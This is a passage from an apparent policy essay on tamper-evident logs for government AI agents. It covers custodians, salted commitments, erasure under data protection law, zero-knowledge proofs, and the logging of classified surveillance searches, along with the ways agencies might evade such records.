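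Copies held outside the executive protect only the entries already sent. The executive can stop sending new entries and wait for somebody to sue. In the dispute over the Presidential Records Act, seven weeks passed between the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and Bates's order. If an agency stopped sending entries for that long, a court could order it to supply them later, but nobody outside the agency would know whether it had changed them in the meantime.

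### How an executive could switch the log off

A legal opinion is the most open way for the executive to refuse. The executive could also move an AI system to an office that claims the law does not cover it. FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures* reports that the government's ethics office has struggled to review parts of the Executive Office of the President under several administrations because officials said those parts were not "agencies". In the audit the article describes, GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel but obtained the training and disclosure records it wanted for only 64. The law should therefore cover any AI system that acts with government money or data, whichever office runs it.

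Officials could do the same thing more quietly by connecting an agent to the payment system through a route without a recorder. The engineers who noticed would work for the agency, and their protection against dismissal is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a pending appeal, over the administration's dismissal of two immigration judges, that could affect federal workers more widely.

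Noticing missing tree heads would not restart the log, but it would at least give the custodians a date and time to put before Congress or a court. GAO's staff had much less evidence when, according to emails quoted by the Daily Herald, a health department lawyer told them that the department's "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close the matter.

O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials who willfully deploy AI in a prohibited use, and for companies that willfully help them. Congress could apply a similar rule to running an agent without its recorder. A software company that feared prosecution might then refuse to connect the agent, even if the agency's own staff felt unable to.

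The law could also provide that an AI system's decision to stop a payment has no legal effect without the required receipts. The claimant would not have to wait for GAO to sue. She could tell the judge that the agency had no receipts for 12 March, and the agency would have to produce them or resume her payments. Thousands of people with a direct interest in the log could therefore enforce it, whereas a law that relied on GAO would depend on one official nominated by the president. The rule would not help a person whose file an agent had secretly searched, because she would not know there was anything to challenge.

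## How can personal data be protected in a log that cannot be edited?

The March entry identifies the claimant, lists the files the agent read about her and gives the reason it stopped her payment. An entry about a medical review might include a diagnosis. Every extra copy makes the evidence harder to destroy, but it also gives a thief or a careless employee another chance to leak it. If each of five custodians has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are unrelated, the chance that at least one custodian leaks the log that year is about 4.9%. The custodians cannot remove an entry from the tree afterwards without changing the top hash.

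Personal data can be kept out of the tree, in a separate store that the custodians can lock and eventually empty. The tree instead contains a short code for each piece of data.

### Salted commitments

A plain hash, the simplest code, does not protect data that are short or predictable. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, so someone who stole the log could hash them all and look for a match. A machine that tests a billion hashes a second would finish in one second. If the agency's software offers 20 standard reasons for stopping a payment, the thief could find the recorded reason in at most 20 guesses.

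A salted commitment prevents this. The recorder generates a secret random value, called the salt, joins it to the data and hashes the result:

`C = H(salt || data)`

In the March entry, the data might be "did not answer review letter", and the tree contains only C. A thief who guesses the right reason cannot confirm it without the salt, and there are too many possible 32-byte salts to try them all (the number has 78 digits). In September, the agency gives the judge the salt and the text. Her software hashes them and compares the result with C. To pass off "undeclared earnings" as the original reason, the agency would need a different salt that produced the same C when hashed with those words, and in practice nobody can find one.

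The recorder needs a new salt for every piece of data. If it used the same salt for everything, two entries about the same claimant would contain the same code for her number, and a thief could link them. The salts must also all have the same length. Otherwise, an agency that had committed to "not eligible" could later claim that "not" and the space after it were part of the salt, and that the data was only "eligible".

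*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares a commitment to a sealed document in a safe place. It proposes that agencies publish commitments to their decision software before using it, and to the data and outcome of each decision afterwards. It also notes that an agency can commit to nonsense, or destroy what it needs to open the commitment. A judge would then know that the agency had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. The paper suggests that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents, as American courts may do when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

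The claimant might win her appeal on that assumption, but an investigator could not learn from it what the agency had done. The custodians therefore still need encrypted copies of the text and the salts.

### Opening one field at a time

The recorder makes a separate commitment to each of the entry's nine fields, so the agency can give the judge the text and salts for the instructions and the output without revealing the other seven fields. With a single commitment to the whole entry, she would have to see all of it or none of it. The inclusion proof works without the withheld fields because the tree covers only the commitments.

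An auditor checking whether a faulty model version stopped other people's payments would need the version and effect fields from thousands of entries, but no names. For the same reason, Racioppi's Mandato proxy would store the sensitive details of tool calls as cryptographic commitments.

Whoever chooses which fields of a log entry to disclose can mislead the reader. For example, an agency could show a judge the agent's output, which mentions earnings, but withhold the list of data the agent consulted, which contains no earnings records. The judge can at least see that the entry has a withheld field for the data consulted, and ask for it.

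Closed fields also make the log harder to search, because a custodian cannot look for odd patterns in text it cannot read. The recorder should therefore leave open the fields that reveal little about a person, such as the model version, the type of command and the legal authority. The claim number needs its own commitment so that it can be hidden while the command stays readable.

### Erasing the data without breaking the log

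When the agency no longer has a reason to keep the March data, the holders can delete the text and the salt. C stays in the tree, so every hash above it stays the same and the old proofs still work. Without the salt, nobody can use C to test a guess about the claimant.

Encrypted copies are easier to erase if each entry has its own key. Destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including those on forgotten backup disks. If all the entries shared one key, destroying it to erase one claimant's data would erase everyone's.

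Erasing data by destroying its encryption key is less certain than deleting the data. Nobody can prove that no copy of the key survives, and a printed copy of the entry remains readable. Someone might also break the encryption decades later. The custodians should therefore delete the encrypted copies as well, which they can do without affecting the tree.

Even then, the log shows the time of the entry, its position and the system involved. A neighbour who knows when the claimant's payment stopped might pick out her entry. A sudden run of 900 entries reveals a batch, and a single entry from a clinic for a rare disease might identify the patient. The recorder can make all the encrypted texts the same length so that their size reveals nothing. It could also round the times in any public version, but the custodians need the exact times to notice delays.

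### Who should hold the keys

If an agency can destroy the key needed to read a record, it can destroy evidence. It could erase the reason recorded in March in August, a month before the appeal, and say that it was protecting the claimant's privacy. Giving every custodian a copy of the key would prevent this, but it would bring back the original risk of a leak.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids both problems. The recorder splits the key into five shares, gives one to each custodian and deletes the original. Any three shares are enough to rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it. If each custodian again has a 1% risk of a breach, the chance that three or more suffer one in the same year is about one in 100,000. To erase an entry, three custodians must destroy their shares, because the remaining two cannot rebuild the key. A president who controlled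 three of the five custodians could therefore read the log and erase it.

Custodians also need to check what they store, because they cannot tell whether an encrypted text matches C, and a dishonest recorder could send meaningless data. They could jointly open a random 1% of entries. If the recorder had sent 200 bad entries, this check would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. But a single bad entry about one claimant would go undetected 99% of the time, which is another reason not to let the agency control the recorder.

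A law could set these conditions for erasing an entry:

- The time limits for appeals and audits have passed.
- The claimant has had notice and a chance to object, since she may need the evidence more than the agency does.
- A court or an independent data protection authority has approved the erasure.
- The operator adds an entry recording the number of the erased entry, the date, the legal ground and the person who approved it.

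The custodians could then count the erasures and ask about any sudden increase. Destroying the key to a U.S. federal record would presumably be treated as destroying the record, so the agency would also need a records schedule approved by the National Archives. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a cryptographic proposal for government records, includes "accountable deletion" among its goals.

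### Proving that the agency followed a rule

An auditor can sometimes check a decision without opening the log entry. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a contractor proves that she has paid enough tax without disclosing her prices.

Suppose the benefits agency has a rule that the agent must stop a payment if the claimant has not answered a review letter within 30 days. The agency makes one commitment to the software that applies the rule, one to the claimant's data and one to the decision. It then produces a proof that running this software on these data gives this decision. An auditor could check all 900 decisions in a batch without reading any files. If every proof refers to the same software commitment, she also knows that the agency used the same rule for everyone.

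To make such a proof, the agency's computer breaks the calculation into small arithmetic steps and commits to the results. The auditor's software combines these steps using random values the agency could not predict, then checks a few equations. If the agency cheated in even one step, the equations will almost certainly fail. The agency's computer mixes in more random values so the equations do not reveal the data.

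Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the lottery in which the US State Department awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Because of programming errors, the department first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect the department of favouritism. Under the proposal, it would commit to its software and to every application, draw a random number that it could not control, and prove that the announced winners followed from these. Officials could still add invented applications and give any winning places to people they favoured, and Kroll and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that nobody has done this. The benefits agency could similarly invent a date for the review letter, and the proof would still succeed.

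The amount of computation needed for a proof depends on the calculation being proved. Comparing two dates takes little, and *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which applies similar methods to court orders for surveillance, reports that they run efficiently. Proving a language model's run takes much more, because the model performs billions of operations for every word. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, an agency could prove a few disputed steps but not everything an agent did in a day.

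Many legal rules are also hard to translate into software, such as one that excuses a claimant who had a "good reason" for not answering. And a rule can be unfair even when the agency applies it consistently. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. If the agency sends letters to outdated addresses, people who move frequently will lose their payments even though every proof succeeds. Kroll and colleagues accept that verified software may implement a bad or unlawful policy.

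### What data protection law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data for a legal obligation, a public task or a legal claim. The agency therefore could not cite the claimant's privacy to justify erasing the reason from March while her appeal was pending. But these exceptions apply only while the data are needed, so they do not justify keeping her data permanently.

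The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, with very few changes according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A blockchain is a shared database that many participants copy and can only add to. A log with a few chosen custodians resembles a "permissioned" blockchain, in which an authority decides who may take part. After a public consultation, the EDPB (2026) kept its preference for this type because it makes it easier to establish who is responsible for the data.

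The EDPB strongly discourages storing personal data as plain text on a blockchain. It treats encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data too, so a custodian that held only commitments would probably still have duties under the GDPR. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to meet those duties. If the designers did not plan for erasure, complying may require deleting the whole chain.

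The guidelines are less clear about which codes are acceptable. In one passage the EDPB presents salted hashes as a protective measure, but it later advises against putting hashed or encrypted personal data on a blockchain, because the data would be difficult to erase or correct. It is more favourable to commitments from a "perfectly hiding" scheme, which become useless once the holder deletes the data and the random value.

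The formula C = H(salt || data) hides the data only from attackers with limited computing power, so it is not perfectly hiding. In a perfectly hiding scheme, every possible text fits the same commitment with some random value, so no computer could work out the original. But for the same reason, a powerful enough future computer could open the commitment to a different text. No scheme gives perfect protection against both attacks, so the designers have to decide whether the claimant's secret or the evidence needs the stronger guarantee.

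Correcting personal data is easier than erasing it, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one, even though the earlier one remains visible. If the law requires the agency to erase the mistake, the agency would have to destroy the data behind the commitment.

A law that set up the log could limit some of these rights, but Article 23 of the GDPR would require the limits to be necessary, proportionate and strictly defined. The EDPB adds that legislators who require a blockchain should specify how public its contents may be. For the benefits log, the law would need to set out who may open an entry, on what grounds, and when the custodians must erase it.

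The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask an agency to correct its records about them, but it gives them no general right to have those records erased. If the agency refuses a correction, the person can file a statement of disagreement, which the agency must include whenever it later discloses the disputed record. In an append-only log, the statement could be a new entry linked to the disputed one.

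The Privacy Act's disclosure rules matter more for the choice of custodians. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record, but the Act makes exceptions for GAO, for congressional committees on matters within their jurisdiction, and for court orders. The exception for court orders would not cover a court registry that received every entry automatically, because the registry would not be acting under an order in a particular case. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2001 that the exception for committees generally does not cover a ranking minority member. Congress would therefore need to explicitly authorise copies for court registries and ranking minority members. It would also have to write privacy rules for GAO and its own committees, because the Act binds executive agencies and not Congress.

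### How hiding names failed in Certificate Transparency

A milder version of this conflict arose in Certificate Transparency. A public log of website certificates reveals the names of a company's internal servers, and sometimes of products it has not announced. The IETF's working group developed a way to replace parts of a name with question marks. The log would show a certificate for "secretserver.secretdivision.example.com" as "?.secretdivision.example.com".

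In *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) asked the industry on behalf of Google's Chrome browser how much redaction to allow. He ruled out unlimited redaction, because outsiders could learn nothing from an entry such as "*.?.com" about whether a certificate authority had behaved properly. Some companies worried even about "?.example.com", because the domain's owner would know that a certificate existed, but not whether it was for the main website or a test server run by another team. Another participant, Nick Lamb, expected certificate authorities to abuse any exception and then claim that the rules were too complicated.

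The certificate authority Symantec offered its customers redaction anyway and set up a separate log for the redacted entries. Chrome had started requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates after Google caught it issuing unauthorised ones for google.com and 75 other domains. Sleevi (2016) announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept the redacted entries, but left open the possibility of a better design.

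The customers' choices of which names to hide supported the sceptics. Ayer found in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that Chase and United Airlines had hidden the names of public websites, which protected nothing. Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs had probably done the same. Ayer thought Symantec's confusing instructions might be to blame. United replaced its certificates before Chrome 53 came out, but Chrome 53 blocked visitors to a Chase site.

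Predictable data was also a problem for the engineers. Stradling and Messeri (2017) proposed replacing each hidden part of a name with a hash, but warned that anyone could recover common words such as "www" by guessing. In *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, Messeri lists versions with a salt and reports that certificate authorities and browser makers were both unhappy. The working group had already moved redaction out of the next version of its rules, and the separate proposal expired in July 2017, according to the IETF's document tracker. According to Chrome's current documentation, its developers have no plans to support hidden names, because dishonest certificate authorities could use them to conceal dangerous certificates.

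Chrome never accepted redaction, so nobody showed that an attacker had exploited it. But the episode does show that organisations readily hide harmless information when they can choose what to hide. A government cannot follow Chrome and publish everything, but it can take that choice away from the agency. The law could list the fields that the recorder must leave readable, and let the custodians open a sample of the rest without the agency's permission.

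## How can classified actions be logged?

Unlike the disability claimant, who knows that her payment stopped, a person whose messages an intelligence agency has read usually never finds out, so she has no reason to ask a judge for a log entry. Officials can also abuse their power more easily in secret work because few people see it. The executive decides what is secret and who may see it. In the United States, members of Congress and federal judges don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and executive agencies issue them. An agency could therefore give a custodian a complete log but allow hardly anyone there to read it.

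Suppose an intelligence agency keeps a database of messages it has intercepted from foreigners abroad, including some that they exchanged with Americans. On 5 May, an analyst asks an AI agent to find out what a foreign diplomat knows about a trade negotiation. Within a minute the agent runs 40 searches, and 12 of them use the name, email address or telephone number of an American journalist who has criticised the agency. The diplomat may have been trying to recruit her, or the request about him may have been a pretext for reading her messages. The log entries would contain the analyst's instruction, the search terms, the legal authority claimed and the number of messages the agent opened.

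### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* why AI makes classified national security decisions harder to oversee. These decisions already take place in a "black box", because outsiders struggle to check them. Many AI systems are black boxes too, since even their programmers generally cannot tell how a system reached a recommendation. When an agency uses such a system for secret work, outsiders cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it.

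A log would help mainly with the secrecy. An overseer with access to the entries could see both the agent's search for the journalist and the analyst's instruction. If the instruction did not mention her, the overseer might still not know why the model chose her name.

Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, without assuming that officials act in bad faith. Her example in Miller Center's *Losing public law values* is from the Vietnam War, when the White House made a false claim about a North Vietnamese attack on two American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. She thinks Congress would probably have given President Johnson much narrower authority to use force if more officials and legislators had known the truth.

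Her remedies include a law on high-risk national security AI, regular reports to Congress and a joint committee with permanent expert staff. She also looks to foreign allies, states and technology companies, which sometimes control information or infrastructure that the government needs. A log would let these overseers examine individual actions instead of relying on the executive's summary in a report.

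### Existing oversight of secret searches

The journalist's case resembles searches under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret, reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. The FBI can search the collected data for Americans' information, and the law requires sign-off, a written justification and a record for these searches. FedScoop's *Lawmakers, privacy advocates push for reform of government surveillance rules* quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who told Congress that the government made more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024. She said the real number might be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all its searches.

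A ruling the court signed on 17 March 2026 shows how an agency can leave searches out of its own records. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Wired reported that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. An analyst could search broadly, then narrow the results to one American. The New York Times reported that the court considered this a search of that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department was appealing, and the court allowed collection to continue for another year.

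Homeland Security Newswire's critical commentary *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says the agencies had not logged the filtering as searches, so it was left out of audits and the annual count. The missing records also make the FBI's published 98.9% compliance rate hard to interpret. If staff made 1,000 recorded searches and broke the rules in 11, the rate would be 98.9%. If they also made 200 unrecorded searches without approval, the real rate would be about 82%.

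A recorder between the agent and the database would capture each filter command, however the agency's lawyers classified it. It would miss any filtering the analyst did on another computer after downloading the broad results. A law that requires a log should therefore define the actions to record by what data the system selects or displays, so that an agency cannot avoid an entry by deciding that a filter is not a search.

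AI makes this definition more important, because an agent can try dozens of search terms in the time an analyst needs for one. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models in this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. In April, the House passed a renewal that would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American each month, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. The reviewers would work for the executive branch and could review only the searches they knew about. A separate bill from September 2026 addresses monitoring AI use under Section 702. To catch a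 case like the filters, its monitors would need records that the agency could not limit to activity it called a query.

The new Congress may be more willing to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that incoming chairs have promised oversight of surveillance.

Covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without revealing its role, has a different procedure. The president must approve the operation in writing and normally inform both intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, he may limit notice to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and most senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Deeks suggests the covert action law as a model for high-risk AI. The law's guarantee that both parties hear about an operation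 would be worth copying. But the eight usually have to work without their expert staff, and they could not review an agent's searches one by one.

### Four ways to share a secret entry

The agency could give outsiders the text of the journalist's entry, an encrypted copy, a code that would reveal any later change to the entry, or only a total that includes it.

| Design | Who learns what, and when | What an adversary could learn |
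|---|---|---|
| Full copies to cleared custodians | The custodians can read the entry on 5 May | Everything, if a spy gets into one custodian |
| Encrypted copies with shared keys | The custodians can read the entry when enough of them agree | The number and timing of entries, if a spy gets into one custodian |
| Public commitments, opened later | The public knows on 5 May that an entry exists, and can read it years later | The number and timing of entries, without breaking in anywhere |
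| Published totals with proofs | The public learns how many searches the agency made in a period, but never reads the entry | Changes in the totals |

#### Full copies

Full copies are the most useful for finding abuse. Staff at the surveillance court or an intelligence committee could look for every search that named a journalist, without waiting for her to complain. They could also compare each of those searches with the analyst's other searches. An adversary who watched the network link could count the entries even if they were encrypted, so the agency would have to send data at a constant rate all day, filling any gaps with blank messages.

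Reading the copies would take more staff or better software than Congress has now. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that the Senate's cybersecurity office allows staff to use three AI chat services but has not authorised agents such as Claude Code or Codex. The approved services cannot independently open internal Senate drives or email. A committee that received millions of entries would probably want an AI system to search them, and that system would need to be secured separately.

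#### Encrypted copies with shared keys

The custodians could instead create a key that exists only as separate shares. The recorder encrypts every entry with the matching public key. To open the journalist's entry, each participating custodian uses its share to calculate a partial decryption, and software combines these to recover the text. Nobody has to assemble the whole key on one machine, and the other entries remain encrypted.

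If n custodians hold shares and any t of them can together read an entry, any n − t + 1 can block reading by refusing to take part. With five custodians and a threshold of two, a spy needs to compromise only two, but four must refuse to block an investigation. Raising the threshold to four means a spy must compromise four custodians, but also lets any two block an investigation.

The designers should therefore ask how many holders a foreign service might compromise (s) and how many the executive might persuade to refuse (e). The threshold has to satisfy this condition:

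`s + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − e`

To protect against two compromised holders and two refusals, the designers need at least five holders, and with five the threshold must be three. The executive gains little by obtaining shares to read entries, because the agency already has the text. The executive's main reason to influence the holders would be to stop them from opening an entry.

Custodians who hold locked copies also can't be sure which entries to open. The law could require them to open both a random sample and every entry in which an agent searched for an American without a court order. The recorder would have to mark those searches with a code that the custodians could read without opening the entries.

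#### Public commitments

With public commitments, the agency immediately publishes a code for each entry, then releases the text once it no longer needs to be secret. Anyone can then check whether the agency has changed the text. The wait might be five years or fifty, so this design is more useful to historians than to journalists.

The codes hide the text of the log entries but still show when entries are made and how many there are. A foreign service could send a suspicious message through a channel it thought the agency was monitoring, then see whether 40 new codes appeared within a minute. If no burst of codes followed several of these messages, the service might conclude that the channel was safe.

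To avoid revealing how much activity there is, the recorder could publish the same number of codes every hour and fill unused places with dummies. Custodians with security clearance would check that the dummies contained nothing. The fixed number has to exceed the number needed in the busiest hour, because extra codes during a crisis would reveal the crisis.

#### Published totals

A total gives the public a sense of scale without identifying anyone. The agency might publish that its agents made 4,000 searches for Americans in six months, 3,900 of them with approval, and prove that these figures match the entries behind the public codes. The journalist would not learn whether any of those searches were for her. An adversary would learn little from a national total every six months, but a weekly total for one region could reveal much more, especially to an embassy that knew what its own staff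 had been doing that week.

Some of these designs work well together. The surveillance court already handles these secrets, so it could hold readable copies. The intelligence committees and GAO could hold encrypted copies. The public could receive a padded list of codes and a total every six months.

### A cryptographic design for secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2018, is the most detailed work on public codes and totals. It concerns ordinary criminal investigations, in which a law enforcement agency asks a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. The agency takes the order to the company, which complies or contests it. Judges often seal these orders, and companies may not tell the user. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from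 US law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, complained that courts forgot to unseal orders, that almost nobody appealed, and that neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance took place. He proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public more assurance than the cover sheets would, while revealing less about each case.

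The design assumes that judges follow the procedure, though they may forget about expired seals and should not see other courts' secrets. It assumes that agencies and companies may cheat, and the paper cites a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. It also assumes that some members of the public may be criminals looking for signs of an investigation.

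The judge, agency and company each post to a public append-only log:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. It can prove, for example, that both contain the same email address without revealing the address.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the order covered them.

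If linking a request to an order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without showing which one. If a judge in a quiet district worries that posting even a commitment would alert a local gang, she could post it through an appeals court or use a signature that identifies her only as a member of a group of judges.

The courts also calculate national totals without showing one another their figures. Suppose one judge has issued seven orders and another has issued four. The first judge splits her seven into random numbers that add up to it, such as 52, −61 and 16, and sends one to each of three servers. The second splits her four into −20, 33 and −9 and does the same. Each server adds the two numbers it receives, and the three results, 32, −28 and 7, add up to 11. No server learns either judge's figure. In the actual design, each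 judge sends shares to 12 appeals courts, and her figure stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest and secure.

Frankle and colleagues built prototypes of the calculations and proofs, and measured these times:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Add up figures from 300 judges, with every judge taking part in the whole calculation | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges through 12 appeals courts | Less than 20 seconds |
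| Produce a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check a proof that a request matches a known order | A few milliseconds |
| Check a proof that hides the order among 1,000 | About a third of a second |

One computer with 16 processor cores simulated all the courts, and the 20 seconds exclude the time judges need to send in their shares. Counting how many judges had issued more than ten orders to Google would be slower. Such counts took tens of minutes in the largest tests, which is acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year.

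The time needed to compute proofs would matter more for an AI agent than for a court order. A court order takes hours or days, so a minute of computing hardly matters. If each proof took three seconds, the agent's 40 searches would need two minutes of computing on that machine, and 10,000 searches would need more than eight hours. The agency could prove facts about searches in batches, or use newer proof software, which the design allows.

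The proof software also needs keys, and anyone who kept the random numbers used to generate them could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, preferably from different branches of government, generate the keys together, so that the keys are safe if at least one institution is honest.

Who can see an action matters more than its speed. With a court order, the company receives the agency's request and can tell the judge if the agency posted something different. The analyst's agent searches a database that the agency already has, so no company sees the search. Frankle and colleagues concede that an agency and a company working together could post nothing, or post consistent false records. In criminal cases, they rely on trial judges to check that the evidence has a proper record, but intelligence about the journalist might never reach a trial.

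They still suggest extending the design to the surveillance court, which has expressed concern that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. Goldwasser, one of the paper's authors, had proposed proofs for that court's secret decisions a year earlier with Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. With a separate recorder in front of the database, the proofs would depend less on the agency's honesty.

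Researchers have since extended the idea. In 2019, Panwar, Vishwanathan, Misra and Bos presented SAMPL, which uses a public ledger and similar proofs to identify an agency or company that exceeds a court order. In 2021, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer designed systems that tie police access to encrypted messages to a record on a public ledger. These are research designs, and in May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues listed as an open question whether AI could audit government AI without revealing sensitive information.

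Congress has considered a simpler answer to Judge Smith's complaint. The Government Surveillance Transparency Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in 2026, would require law enforcement to notify people about court-ordered surveillance of their data. It would also create a procedure for unsealing applications once disclosure no longer endangered an investigation, as FedScoop reports.

### More copies, more targets for spies

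Security services can argue that every custodian gives foreign spies another target. A spy who read the journalist's entry would learn that the agency was reading the diplomat's messages, and the diplomat would stop sending them. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Even if that figure is too high, losing a few important sources could do real damage.

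The likely custodians have also had security problems. In August 2025, the federal courts said they were strengthening protections for sensitive documents after sophisticated attacks on their case management system. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China might have reached the systems that American internet providers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of surveillance targets to learn which of its own people are being watched.

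An extra readable copy adds to the risk of a leak, even though the agency's original is vulnerable too. Edward Snowden, for example, took his documents while working for a contractor at the National Security Agency.

Shared keys are better because a spy who breaks into one custodian's systems still cannot read its copy. The protection weakens if the custodians decrypt thousands of entries and keep the text on ordinary computers, so they should read entries in secure rooms and delete the decrypted text afterwards. The encryption may also not stay secure for decades, so the most sensitive entries might need to stay on machines with no outside connection.

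Witnesses that receive only padded tree heads hold almost nothing worth stealing, and they could still expose an alteration. Security is therefore a good reason not to give five bodies readable copies, but it does not justify leaving the only record with the agency. A sensible arrangement would have very few readable copies, several encrypted ones, and as many witnesses as the government wanted.

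### Who can challenge a classification

A custodian who reads the journalist's entry and concludes that the search was illegal may still be unable to tell her. IBTimes UK reported that Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues in April that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems". The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. By 27 October it had done neither, so the public still had to rely on leaks and hints.

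President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access could challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. But the panel's members all worked in the executive branch, and a later president can rewrite the order.

A member of the public can request the entry under the Freedom of Information Act and ask a judge to review a refusal, though judges usually defer to the agency on national security. If the journalist sued over the search itself, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which Rozenshtein lists among the barriers to judicial review. She would also have to show that the search happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could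 not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so.

Congress can publish a secret without the president's consent. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, after the president chose not to object. The Constitution also protects what individual members say in the chamber. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing. But the formal procedures need a majority, and a member who acts alone may lose access to secrets.

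Agency staff could help if they were free to speak to legislators, and Forethought recommends changing the whistleblower rules in national security work, especially to allow this. The change would help less if AI systems had replaced most of the people who might report an abuse.

A log could require the executive to justify continued secrecy. Each entry would have an opening date, and the agency would have to persuade a judge to postpone it. If the date passed without an extension, the custodians could use their shared keys to open the entry. The surveillance ruling also had a deadline, but the officials who had to meet it benefited from missing it.

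The president might claim a constitutional right to stop the custodians. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over national security information comes primarily from the Constitution, but also that courts usually defer to the president unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress would therefore have to give the custodians this power explicitly, and a court might still strike it down.

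A judge could also release part of an entry. If each field had a separate commitment, the judge could tell the journalist the date of the search and who ordered it, but keep the diplomat's name secret. A journalist who had exchanged messages with only one foreign diplomat could still guess the name, so the judge would have to weigh what those two fields alone would reveal.

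## What can the log not show?

The judge in the disability case can read the March entry only because the agency had connected its benefits agent to a recorder. Otherwise, every custodian would have a complete and unaltered log that didn't mention the claimant. The judge also cannot tell from the entry whether the stated reason is true, or whether somebody gave the real order by telephone. Better design narrows some of these gaps, but no log can close the others, so they need different checks.

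### Systems that nobody connected

An agency can connect to the log only the AI systems it knows about, and its records of them may be poor. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined 82 AI uses that the US Agriculture Department had listed as operational. Of these, 73 had gone into operation without an authorisation, the formal decision in which a senior official accepts a system's security risks. The same 73 were missing from the department's security tracking tool. If the department had connected recorders as part of the authorisation process, a log would have missed 89% of the 82 uses.

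The Agriculture Department at least knew about all 82, because the staff responsible had reported them in an annual survey. But the inspector general could not verify that the survey was complete, and warned of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without IT approval. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* describes a similar finding about the Small Business Administration.

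The Agriculture Department agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase by 30 June 2026, and to set up a process by the end of the year for reviewing authorised systems that gain AI features. The checklist should cover a contract for a new benefits agent, but not a free chatbot that a caseworker would open in a browser.

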